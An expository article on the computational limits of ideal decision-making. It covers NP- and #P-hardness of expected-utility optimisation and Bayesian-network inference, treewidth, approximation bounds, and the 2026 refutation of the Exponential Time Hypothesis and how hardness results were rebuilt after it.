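# Computational limits on programming ideal decision procedures

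## What an ideal decision procedure has to compute

Decision theory studies how an agent should form beliefs and make choices. In its standard account, an ideal agent holds consistent probabilities, revises them correctly when evidence arrives, and always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have argued for a century about whether this is the right ideal, but how a physical machine could meet it is largely a question for computer science. A decision procedure is a program that takes a description of a situation and returns a choice. Since the 1930s, logicians and computer scientists have proved that no program can carry out certain well-defined tasks, and that others would take any program far too long. Decision theory requires an ideal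 agent to perform many tasks of these two kinds.

### The formula and its two costs

Suppose an agent has evidence $e$, a set $A$ of available actions and a set $S$ of states the world might be in. $P(s \mid e)$ is the probability of state $s$ in light of the evidence, and $U(a, s)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. The ideal choice is then

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{s \in S} P(s \mid e)\, U(a, s).$$

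The symbol argmax stands for "the action that makes what follows as large as possible". Take a farmer who can harvest today, for a crop worth 60 whatever the weather, or wait a week, for a crop worth 100 if it stays dry and 20 if it rains. The forecast puts rain at 30 per cent. Waiting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so the farmer should wait. (The formula takes for granted that the action has no influence on the state. Decision theorists disagree about what should replace it when the state includes somebody's prediction of the action.)

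The sum requires inference, which means computing the probabilities of the relevant states from a model and the evidence. The argmax is a separate optimisation step that finds the available option with the highest expected utility. With two actions and two states, both take very little computation.

The work of summing over states and comparing actions grows exponentially with the number of parts that states and actions have. Even a small model, with 50 yes-or-no variables describing the state of the world, has $2^{50}$ states, about $10^{15}$. A machine that handles a billion terms a second needs thirteen days to add them up for a single action. If the action consists of 40 yes-or-no decisions, there are $2^{40}$ combined options, about $10^{12}$. Repeating the sum for every option involves roughly $10^{27}$ terms, which would take the same machine 39 billion years, nearly three times the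 age of the universe. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more variables in the same time.

A decision problem that takes only a few pages to describe can have more options than anyone could list. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021), an economics paper that adds computational constraints to the theory of choice under risk, gives the example of a shopper who chooses from $n$ separate menus with $k$ items on each. The written description grows in proportion to $n$, while the number of possible baskets is $k^n$.

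Still, a large number of options doesn't by itself make a decision problem hard to compute. If the utility of 40 decisions is the sum of their individual utilities, a program can settle each one separately, with 40 small comparisons instead of a trillion. The difficulty depends on whether a shortcut exists for every problem of a given kind. Answering that question requires some terms from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need.

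### Algorithms, reductions and complexity classes

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions, such as the method of long multiplication. The usual mathematical model is the Turing machine, which has an endless tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites them one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Any ordinary programming language can do what a Turing machine can, and the Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no physical computer can do more. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right value for every input after finitely many steps. Multiplication is computable, and so is deciding whether a number is prime. Camara answers the objection that people aren't Turing machines by arguing that if somebody could make the choices that are intractable according to the theorems, others could use that person's choices to solve famous problems for which nobody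 has found an efficient method.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Long multiplication qualifies, since doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. A problem with such an algorithm is called tractable. This standard is generous, since it includes algorithms that take $n^{100}$ steps, which are useless in practice. A theorem that places a problem outside polynomial time therefore usually rules out many impractical algorithms as well as the practical ones.

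What a decision procedure has to compute also depends on how the problem is described. Camara imagines an investor deciding whether to buy into a holding company. If the company lists each subsidiary's prospects, the decision is straightforward. If it instead states that profits will be high provided a certain instance of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities) has a route of length $k$, the investor must first solve that instance. Camara rules out such tricks by assuming plain and systematic descriptions. Hardness results that hold under this assumption are more informative, because the difficulty doesn't come from an obscure description.

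P is the class of yes-or-no problems with polynomial-time algorithms, for example whether a road map contains a route between two towns. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm.

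The central problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of three-term clauses such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast algorithm for satisfiability would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

Cook's method is called reduction, and nearly every hardness theorem in the subject uses it. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is an efficient translation of each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. A fast program for Y can then be used to solve X quickly, so if X is hard, Y must be too. For example, 3-SAT reduces to maximising expected utility. Each variable in the 3-SAT formula becomes a yes-or-no decision, and the utility is 1 if the decisions satisfy all the clauses and 0 otherwise, with no uncertainty.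 The best action has utility 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast program that found the best action for every such utility function would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP. This makes optimisation over many decisions NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, and so not tractable unless P = NP.

Inference leads to problems in the class #P (read "sharp P"), which contains the problems of counting solutions, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Suppose $n$ fair coins set the formula's variables, and the agent is offered a bet that pays 1 if the formula comes out true. The expected utility of the bet is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, so computing it exactly is equivalent to counting those assignments. Even when each clause has only two terms and a program can quickly decide whether a solution exists,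 counting the solutions is as hard as any problem in #P.

PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that ends after a set number of moves. A single winning line of play is not enough as a certificate, because the first player needs a good response to every move the opponent could make, at every turn. Planning under uncertainty has a similar structure, with the planner's choices alternating with events the planner doesn't control.

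NEXP is the analogue of NP in which checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. For example, suppose a short program describes a map with $2^n$ countries by computing whether any given pair shares a border. Deciding whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours match is a problem in NEXP, where even writing down a proposed colouring takes exponential time.

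### How firm the obstacles are

Every problem in P is in NP, every problem in NP is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in NEXP. Mathematicians have proved little about which of these classes differ, so people say "a computer can't do it" about obstacles of very different strength.

Some tasks are uncomputable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is one of them. An agent that had to price bets on whether programs stop would face the same difficulty. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions, and a faster machine would not remove the limit.

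Other tasks are computable given enough time but provably infeasible. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, shows that a machine with exponentially more time can solve strictly more problems, so P and NEXP are different classes. The hardest problems in NEXP, such as colouring a map described by a short program, therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm.

Most of the well-known results about rational choice are weaker than either of these because they are conditional, meaning that they hold only if an unproved assumption is true. An NP-hard problem, for example, is intractable if P ≠ NP. Hardness results for #P and even PSPACE are also conditional, since nobody has proved that PSPACE contains anything outside P.

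### What "in general" means

All these theorems necessarily concern infinite classes of problems. Camara illustrates why with a program that stores one menu and the best option on it. If the input matches the stored menu, the program prints that option. Otherwise, it prints the entire input menu, which amounts to being indifferent among all the options. This program is fast, and its answer for the stored menu is correct. A programmer can add exceptions for any finite list of other menus. A hardness theorem therefore limits how well a single program can do across all the menus it might face, but it can never show that one particular decision is too hard for a program.

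The theorems still have some relevance to real agents, even though these agents face only finitely many decisions in a lifetime. There are $2^{1000}$ possible descriptions of a thousand bits each, and no physical memory can hold a table with an entry for each of them. Camara also considers a more realistic kind of preparation, precomputed advice, which may depend on the size of the problem but not on the particular problem. A tractable procedure may use only a polynomial amount of advice, which rules out the table.

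However, the objection has some force. A theorem about growth implies nothing about any fixed input size, and even if no program succeeds in every case, one may still succeed in nearly all the cases anybody cares about. Computational Complexity explicitly acknowledges that P ≠ NP could coexist with satisfiability solvers and neural networks that do perfectly well on the problems people actually have. NP-hardness is good evidence that no method always works, but it is little evidence about a particular problem, such as tomorrow's schedule.

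### What happened to the assumptions

If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT takes longer than polynomial time, but its running time could still be anything from barely longer to fully exponential. Researchers who wanted sharper results turned to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. According to ETH, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$. Hundreds of papers derived lower bounds from ETH, many of which match the running times of the best known algorithms.

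ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with an independent one. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Both algorithms count satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether one exists, and both run in time

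$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for any constant $c > 0$ the running time is below $2^{cn}$ once $n is large enough. But the ratio of the exponent to $n$ falls very slowly. If the hidden constant is one and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still $0.97n$, which saves almost nothing over trying every assignment.

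*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains where the slowness comes from. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting of assignments into a very large sum over a network of $K$ nodes, with an edge between every pair. Each edge carries a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of strings on the edges that meet there. The sum adds up, over all possible strings, the product of the corresponding table entries across all the nodes. (With three nodes, this is ordinary matrix multiplication followed by a trace.) The algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of simpler sums, some added and some subtracted, each of which is quick to evaluate in its own order. It then merges nodes into groups and repeats the rewriting on the merged network.

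Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes $K$, which doubles $\log K$, and cuts the exponent, measured per bit on the edges, by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$. The exponent therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log K}$, which is the source of the square root in the running time. To beat the existing algorithms on general 3-SAT, the exponent has to fall to the order of $10^{-4}$, which by this rule requires a $\log K$ of around $10^8$, ignoring constants.

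The constants are a further obstacle. Majdoddin estimates that the algorithm Anthropic published overtakes the best existing methods at about $2^{2.2 \text{ trillion}}$ variables. Majdoddin's improved version lowers this crossover point to about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$, a number with about 2.6 billion digits. (The observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.) These figures use only the main term of the proved running time, so they underestimate the size at which the proved bound beats existing methods. Even for very sparse formulas, with as many clauses as variables, the improved crossover is about $2^{420}$ clauses. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, computes that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

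The new algorithm therefore doesn't affect any running program. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which they guess values for the variables and, on reaching a contradiction, record a new clause that blocks the same mistake later. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. Someone may still find a quite different subexponential algorithm that becomes faster at a reasonable problem size. But Majdoddin proves, within a simplified cost model, that algorithms built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's cannot gain anything on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, however well they are tuned.

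Theorems that assumed ETH have lost their proofs, but they may still be true, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Some have turned out to be false. For example, ETH implied that solving Cluster Editing takes time exponential in $k$. This is the problem of adding or deleting at most $k$ links to turn a network into separate groups, with every pair linked inside a group and no links between groups. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that beats that bound. The algorithm required a new reduction, because the fast algorithm for 3-SAT did not carry over automatically.

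Most of the structure can be rebuilt on the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, publishing as the MIT Hardness Group, 2026) proposes going back to it. SH is the conjecture that no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^c}$ for any fixed $c$ below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms shrink the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of $L$, so they do not refute SH.

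Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for carrying old results over. If a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size $s$ into an instance of another problem of size about $s^b$, then, assuming SH, no algorithm solves instances of size $N$ of that problem in time $2^{N^{1/b - \varepsilon}}$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. For the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a planar network once, the reduction squares the size, so $b = 2$. ETH had ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$, and SH rules out $N^{0.49}$. At a million points, $\sqrt{N}$ is 1,000 and $N^{0.49}$ is about 870. The SH bound is weaker, but it still shows that the problem is infeasible at scale.

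Under SH, one can no longer distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor, such as $k$ and $k \log k$, as some of the most admired ETH results did. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under $FPT \neq W[1]$*, recovers some of these results from a different assumption, roughly that no algorithm finds groups of $k$ mutual friends in a network of $n$ people in time $F(k) \cdot n^c$, with the same $c$ for every $k$. ETH implies this assumption, but researchers have not proved that the assumption implies ETH, so the refutation of ETH does not refute it.

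Plain NP-hardness results never depended on ETH. They need only P ≠ NP, which is weaker than SH and remains open. The new algorithms also don't speed up every problem in NP. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take around $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup is lost. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove it in Fortnow's lifetime, but admits to having given up on predicting what AI will prove next. A proof that P = NP would invalidate every result that assumes P ≠ NP, though the algorithm behind it might be too slow to run.

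## Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule in a network of variables

Bayes' rule tells an agent who learns $e$ to replace the old probability of $x$ with

$$P(x \mid e) = \frac{P(x, e)}{P(e)}.$$

Most of the computation in Bayes' rule goes into the numerator and denominator, because each is a sum over every possible combination of values for the unobserved variables. Even listing a probability for every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables takes $2^{30}$ numbers, about a billion.

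Bayesian networks are the standard solution to the storage problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into $x_i$ are its parents, and each variable has a table with its probability under every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

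$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

If none of the 30 variables has more than two parents, 120 numbers are enough.

Suppose a farmer finds yellow leaves in the orchard. Blight has a prior probability of 10 per cent and drought 20 per cent, independently, and in the network each has an arrow to yellow leaves. The leaves turn yellow with probability 0.05 if neither is present, 0.8 with drought alone, 0.9 with blight alone and 0.95 with both. Adding up the products gives 0.091 for blight together with yellow leaves, and 0.271 for yellow leaves overall, so the probability of blight rises from 10 to 34 per cent. If the farmer then learns that there is a drought, the probability of blight falls to 12 per cent, because the drought already accounts for the leaves.

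This calculation has only four combinations to add up. Every further unobserved variable doubles their number, however compact the tables.

### Encoding a formula as a network

No method shortens the sum in every case unless P = NP, and the proof is a reduction from satisfiability. Take the formula ($x_1$ or $x_2$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_3$). Give each of the three variables a fair coin. Add a node for each bracket, whose table contains only zeros and ones and simply reproduces the truth table of that clause. Then add a node $F$ that is true exactly when both clause nodes are. (A single node with every variable as a parent would also work, but its table would have $2^n$ rows, so the translation would no longer be efficient. Long formulas need a chain of small "and" nodes for the same reason.)

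If $x_1$ is true, $x_3$ must be true and $x_2$ is free. If $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ must be true and $x_3$ is free. So four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, and $P(F = \text{true}) = 1/2$. In general, this probability is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, and it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Gregory Cooper used the link with satisfiability to prove in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Exact inference also amounts to counting satisfying assignments, like pricing the earlier bet on a formula, so it is as hard as any problem in #P. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that the counting remains intractable for simple formulas, including those with no negations and those made only of if-then rules, even when clauses are very short and each variable occurs only a few times. Logical deduction from if-then rules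 is easy, since a program can decide in linear time whether a set of them is satisfiable, but computing the probability of a conclusion is hard.

An agent may also want the best explanation of what it has seen, such as the most probable combination of faults in a machine that has stopped. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, study the case where the explanation covers only some of the unobserved variables. The program has to sum over the rest, such as the signals inside the machine. In the network above, suppose that $F$ is true and the explanation covers only $x_2$. Three satisfying assignments have $x_2$ true and one has it false, so the program should answer "true". When the explanation covers many variables, the program must search through exponentially many candidates, and scoring each one is a counting problem.

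Park and Darwiche prove that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP and very probably much more. (PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.) Two shortcuts can give the wrong answer. One is to find the most probable value of each fault variable separately. The other is to find the most probable state of the entire machine and read off the faults. Finding that state is only NP-complete, but its faults need not be the most probable combination of faults.

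### What approximation can and cannot do

An agent rarely needs a probability to ten decimal places, so an approximation may be enough. Pradhan and Dagum's *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013) distinguishes two standards of accuracy. An estimate of $p$ has absolute error $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p - \varepsilon$ and $p + \varepsilon$, and relative error $\varepsilon$ if it lies between $p(1-\varepsilon)$ and $p(1+\varepsilon)$. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has an absolute error of only one in a million but a relative error of 100%.

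Relative approximation is NP-hard even when no variables have been observed. If the relative error is guaranteed to be below 100 per cent, the estimate of $P(F = \text{true})$ is positive if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so computing the estimate decides satisfiability.

Approximating $P(x)$ to within a given absolute error is easy when there is no evidence to condition on. A program can toss a biased coin for each variable in turn, parents first, using the probabilities in the tables, and repeat this many times. The share of runs in which $x$ occurs estimates $P(x)$. About 26,500 runs bring the absolute error below 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, regardless of the size of the network.

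Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that once there is evidence $e$, approximating $P(x \mid e)$ is NP-hard for any absolute error below 1/2. If a fast program could guarantee such an error, we could use it to find a satisfying assignment for $F$. We would enter the evidence that $F$ is true and estimate the probability that $x_1$ is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability can't be zero, so some satisfying assignment has $x_1$ true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability can't be one, so some satisfying assignment has $x_1$ false. We would fix $x_1$ accordingly, add it to the evidence, and repeat for $x_2$. After $n$ estimates we would have a complete assignment, which we could quickly check against the formula. If the check failed, the formula would be unsatisfiable.

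Always answering "1/2" gives an absolute error of at most 1/2. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic program can guarantee a smaller error. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that a fast randomised program that did so with high probability would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm, and hardly anyone believes such algorithms exist.

The sampling method shows where the trouble comes from. To estimate $P(x \mid e)$, the program can throw away every run that disagrees with the evidence and count how often $x$ occurs in the remainder. If the evidence had a prior probability of one in a million, 26,500 runs will most likely leave nothing to count. Small absolute errors in $P(x, e)$ and $P(e)$ don't help, because the ratio of two numbers near zero can be anything. The program needs small relative errors, and for a probability $\mu$ Pradhan and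 Dagum give the sufficient number of runs as

$$N = \frac{4}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $\mu$ at one in a million, a relative error of 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this comes to two billion. The formula also requires the very quantity that the program is trying to estimate. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that even deciding whether $N$ is finite is NP-hard, since it amounts to deciding whether $\mu$ is zero.

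An agent with detailed observations will usually see evidence that had a low prior probability. If it reads 100 independent sensors, each about equally likely to show either of two values, any combination it sees had a prior probability of about $2^{-100}$. A better method, likelihood weighting, fixes the observed variables at their observed values, samples only the others, and weights each run by how probable it makes the evidence, so no run is discarded. But for a formula with 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, only about one run in $2^{50}$ would have nonzero weight, so the program would still have to find that assignment by chance.

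### Eliminating variables one at a time

Many networks do have a shortcut, and it works however unlikely the evidence is. Consider a chain $x_1 \to x_2 \to \dots \to x_{30}$ of yes-or-no variables, such as whether a machine is running on each of 30 days. Computing the probabilities for $x_{30}$ directly means adding up $2^{30}$ products. But $x_1$ appears in only two tables, its own and that of $x_2$, so the program can deal with it first:

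$$f(x_2) = \sum_{x_1} P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

This takes four multiplications and two additions, and leaves a table of two numbers that no longer depends on $x_1$. The program then combines $f(x_2)$ with $P(x_3 \mid x_2)$, sums out $x_2$ in the same way, and continues along the chain. After 29 rounds and 116 multiplications, it has the exact probabilities for $x_{30}$. If the machine runs on day 1 and keeps its state from one day to the next with probability 0.9, the probability that it is running is 0.9 on day 2, 0.82 on day 3, and 0.5008 on day 30.

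If the agent knows that the machine was off on day 10, the program sets the entries for "on" to zero at that point, continues, and divides by the total at the end. This still takes 116 multiplications.

The general method is variable elimination. To eliminate a variable, the program multiplies together all the tables that include it, sums the variable out and puts the resulting table back with the others. The time and memory required depend on the largest table created, whose size can depend heavily on the order in which variables are eliminated. Suppose one disease has 30 symptoms. Eliminating the symptoms first never produces a table with more than four entries, while eliminating the disease first produces a table over all the symptoms, with $2^{30}$ entries.

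The treewidth of a network is one less than the number of variables in the largest combined table, under the order that minimises that number. It depends only on the network's moralised graph, which links each variable's parents to one another and ignores the direction of the arrows. A chain has treewidth 1, and a square grid of $g \times g$ variables has treewidth $g$. A variable with 20 parents makes the treewidth at least 20, so engineers who build these networks try to keep the number of parents small.

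Most software uses a variant called the junction-tree method. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree, and passes summary tables along the branches, once towards the root and once back. This gives the probabilities for every variable, whereas simple elimination gives them for only one. The time is proportional to the number of variables and exponential in the treewidth. A network of a thousand yes-or-no variables needs around two million table entries if its treewidth is 10, and around $2 \times 10^{18}$ if its treewidth is 50.

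Finding the best elimination order is itself NP-hard, though good rules of thumb exist. Low treewidth is less useful for the partial explanations described above, because taking a maximum and taking a sum don't commute. The program has to eliminate every variable it sums over before any variable it maximises over, and Park and Darwiche note that this often requires much larger tables. They prove the problem remains NP-complete even on polytrees, networks in which at most one path joins any two variables.

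The method also relies on variables with a limited number of values. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows that inference is NP-hard on polytrees that mix yes-or-no variables with continuous ones whose values follow bell curves. Any approximation with absolute error below 0.5 is also NP-hard. The proof encodes the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

An ideal decision procedure also needs consistent probabilities, and low treewidth helps with this. A Bayesian network is consistent by construction, but conditional probabilities collected from several experts may not fit any single distribution. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that detecting such inconsistency is NP-hard in general, and that measuring its exact degree is #P-hard. On networks of bounded treewidth, a program can do inference and measure the inconsistency in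 polynomial time.

### Whether any other structure would do

Low treewidth makes inference easy. Researchers have also tried to prove the converse, that no other property of the graph makes inference easy. Two theorems from around 2010 come close, and the refutation of ETH has affected them very differently.

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, start from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every stated pair is compatible. They give each variable a uniform distribution and each constraint a node that is true when the constraint holds. An "and" over all the constraint nodes then has positive probability exactly when a solution exists. Joining those nodes naively would raise the treewidth enormously, so the construction threads a series of small "and" nodes through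 the tree of clusters, which adds at most three. A lower bound of Dániel Marx for constraint satisfaction then carries over. Assuming ETH, no program that accepts every Bayesian network can run in time

$$f(G)\cdot \lVert B \rVert^{\,o(k/\log k)},$$

where $G$ is the moralised graph, $k$ its treewidth, $\lVert B \rVert$ the length of the network's description, and $f$ any computable function. In other words, the power of the description length has to grow almost as fast as the treewidth.

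The proof of this bound relied on ETH and no longer holds. A weaker bound still follows from the assumption about groups of mutual friends. Let $k$ variables each pick one of $n$ people at random, and add a node for every pair that is true if the two are friends. All the nodes can be true together only if $k$ mutual friends exist, and the shape of the network depends only on $k$. So a program that ran in time $f(G) \cdot \lVert B \rVert^c$, with the same $c$ for every network, would contradict the assumption. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) compares such results and credits Martin Grohe with a theorem of this kind for constraint satisfaction. The exponent must still grow with the treewidth, but it is no longer known how fast.

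Even assuming ETH, the theorem had two limitations. It needs variables with arbitrarily many values, and it applies only to programs that accept every network. Kwisthout and colleagues acknowledge that a program could still exploit special structure, for instance in networks whose graph can be drawn without crossing lines.

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) closes both gaps. It lets the programmer choose the easiest graph of each treewidth $k$ and write a special program for it. Only the numbers in the tables can vary, and all variables are yes-or-no. The running time still grows faster than any power of $k$.

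The proof uses graph minors, which are graphs made from a larger graph by deleting points and lines or by merging two linked points. Inference on a minor is never harder than inference on the original. To delete a line, the program fills the line's table with a constant, so that the line has no effect. To merge two points, it uses a table that forces them to be equal. Every graph that can be drawn without crossing lines is a minor of a fairly small grid, and inference on such graphs is NP-hard. Every graph of large enough treewidth has that grid as a minor. So a fast inference program for any family of graphs with growing treewidth would also solve NP-hard problems quickly. The program needs the list of deletions and mergers that turn its graph into the grid, which could be hard to find. But the list depends only on the size of the problem, so it counts as precomputed advice. The theorem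 therefore assumes that NP-hard problems remain hard for programs with such advice, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The proof also assumed that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid minor is at most some fixed power of the grid's side. This was still a hypothesis when Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote, and the best proven bound was exponential in the fifth power of the side. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved a polynomial bound. The theorem now depends on a single assumption, and the algorithms that refuted ETH don't undermine it.

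Chandrasekaran and colleagues also used ETH to prove sharper bounds, such as time $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{k})}$ for graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, but those proofs no longer hold. The Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) could largely replace ETH. The reduction from 3-SAT squares the size of the problem, so if SH holds even against programs with precomputed advice, $2^{k^{0.49}}$ steps are not enough.

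The popular claim that low treewidth is the only structure that helps is a little too strong. The theorem excludes running times polynomial in the treewidth, but the junction-tree method still takes polynomial time on networks whose treewidth grows without limit, provided it grows only like the logarithm of the number of variables. The theorem also allows an adversary to choose the numbers in the tables, so restricting those numbers can help where restricting the graph can't. Kwisthout's *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations* mentions one possible exception of this kind, dependences that hold only in certain contexts. For example, a heater depends on its thermostat only while the power is on, so a program can skip the thermostat whenever the power is off.

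Memory may limit inference as much as time does. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives reasons to think, assuming a recent conjecture, that deterministic inference needs memory exponential in the treewidth.

### Keeping the probabilities away from zero and one

All the hard networks above contain logical gates, whose probability tables contain only zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby showed in 1997 that approximation becomes much easier without such extremes. Each value of each variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all combinations of its parents' values. The local variance bound, $\Gamma$, is the largest ratio of highest to lowest probability for any value in the network. If every table entry lies between 0.25 and 0.75, $\Gamma$ is at most 3.

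Pradhan and Dagum give the number of samples that guarantees a relative error $\varepsilon$ as at most

$$N \le \frac{4\,\Gamma^{k}}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where $k$ now counts the observed variables plus the ones in the question. With $\Gamma = 3$, two observations and one question, a relative error of 10 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 57,000 samples are enough at any treewidth. With nineteen observations the bound is seven trillion. So the result helps an agent that asks about a large, noisy world after a few observations, and does much less for one with a hundred sensors.

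These are worst-case figures, and a good program can usually stop earlier. Pradhan and Dagum's method divides each sample's weight by an upper limit on what it could have been, adds up the results, and stops once the total passes a fixed threshold, about 1,675 for the error and confidence above. The method doesn't require knowing in advance how unlikely the evidence is, and if the total grows very slowly, the user can see that the problem is hard. Each further decimal digit of precision still multiplies the number of samples by a hundred. The method in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* takes time only proportional to the number of digits, but it needs low treewidth.

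Noise does not make the search for explanations tractable. Park and Darwiche prove that finding the most probable values of part of a network remains NP^PP-complete even if every table entry is as close to 1/2 as one likes and there is no evidence. When the program scores a candidate explanation, the variables in it act as evidence, and there can be many of them.

Another idea is to do the hard work once, replacing the network with a similar model that answers every question quickly. Probabilistic circuits are the leading format. They build a distribution from sums and products, arranged so that a program can compute the probability of any partial observation in time proportional to the circuit's size. (Training a neural network to output the probabilities is a looser version of the same plan.) *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) shows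 that approximating the network with a circuit is also intractable in general. Older results already imply that finding a circuit with a small relative error on every such probability is NP-hard. The paper proves that it is also NP-hard to find a circuit whose total variation distance from the original distribution is within a set bound. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to any event. Keeping it within the bound is a weaker goal, because it doesn't guarantee a small relative error. Unless P = NP, some distributions also have no polynomial-size circuit that meets the bound, so a longer search wouldn't always help.

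### Whether the hard cases matter

People who use these methods may think the hardness results matter little in practice. Approximate inference often gives sensible answers on networks whose treewidth makes exact methods infeasible, and working out why a plant has yellow leaves doesn't require solving an encoded satisfiability problem. Perhaps the hard cases are rare.

Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, accepts the observation but asks what "approximate" means in it. An approximate explanation could be almost as probable as the best one, similar to it in content, among the best few, or identical to it with high probability. Kwisthout argues that all of these are intractable in general. For similarity, no fast program can guarantee to get even one variable of the best explanation right unless P = NP. So if a method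 works well on some class of problems, approximation alone can't be the reason. The problems must have some helpful feature, which would be useful to identify.

Kwisthout proves, for a version of the problem with some additional constraints, that a randomised program can find the best explanation with a small chance of error, even at high treewidth, if that explanation has a high probability. Many everyday judgements plausibly meet this condition. For example, an observer who sees someone fill a kettle can easily infer the goal, but it is much harder to infer the goals of somebody who is pursuing six at once.

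Some direct evidence on rarity also comes from Gao (2012), *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference*, which found that the treewidth of random networks jumps while they are still sparse. For example, a network might have 600 diseases, with three of them chosen at random as the possible causes of each symptom. For large networks in these proportions, the treewidth almost certainly stays at four or below with fewer than 100 symptoms, and is almost certainly proportional to the number of diseases with more than about 380 symptoms. QMR-DT, a real medical database of this type, has about 600 diseases and 4,000 symptoms.

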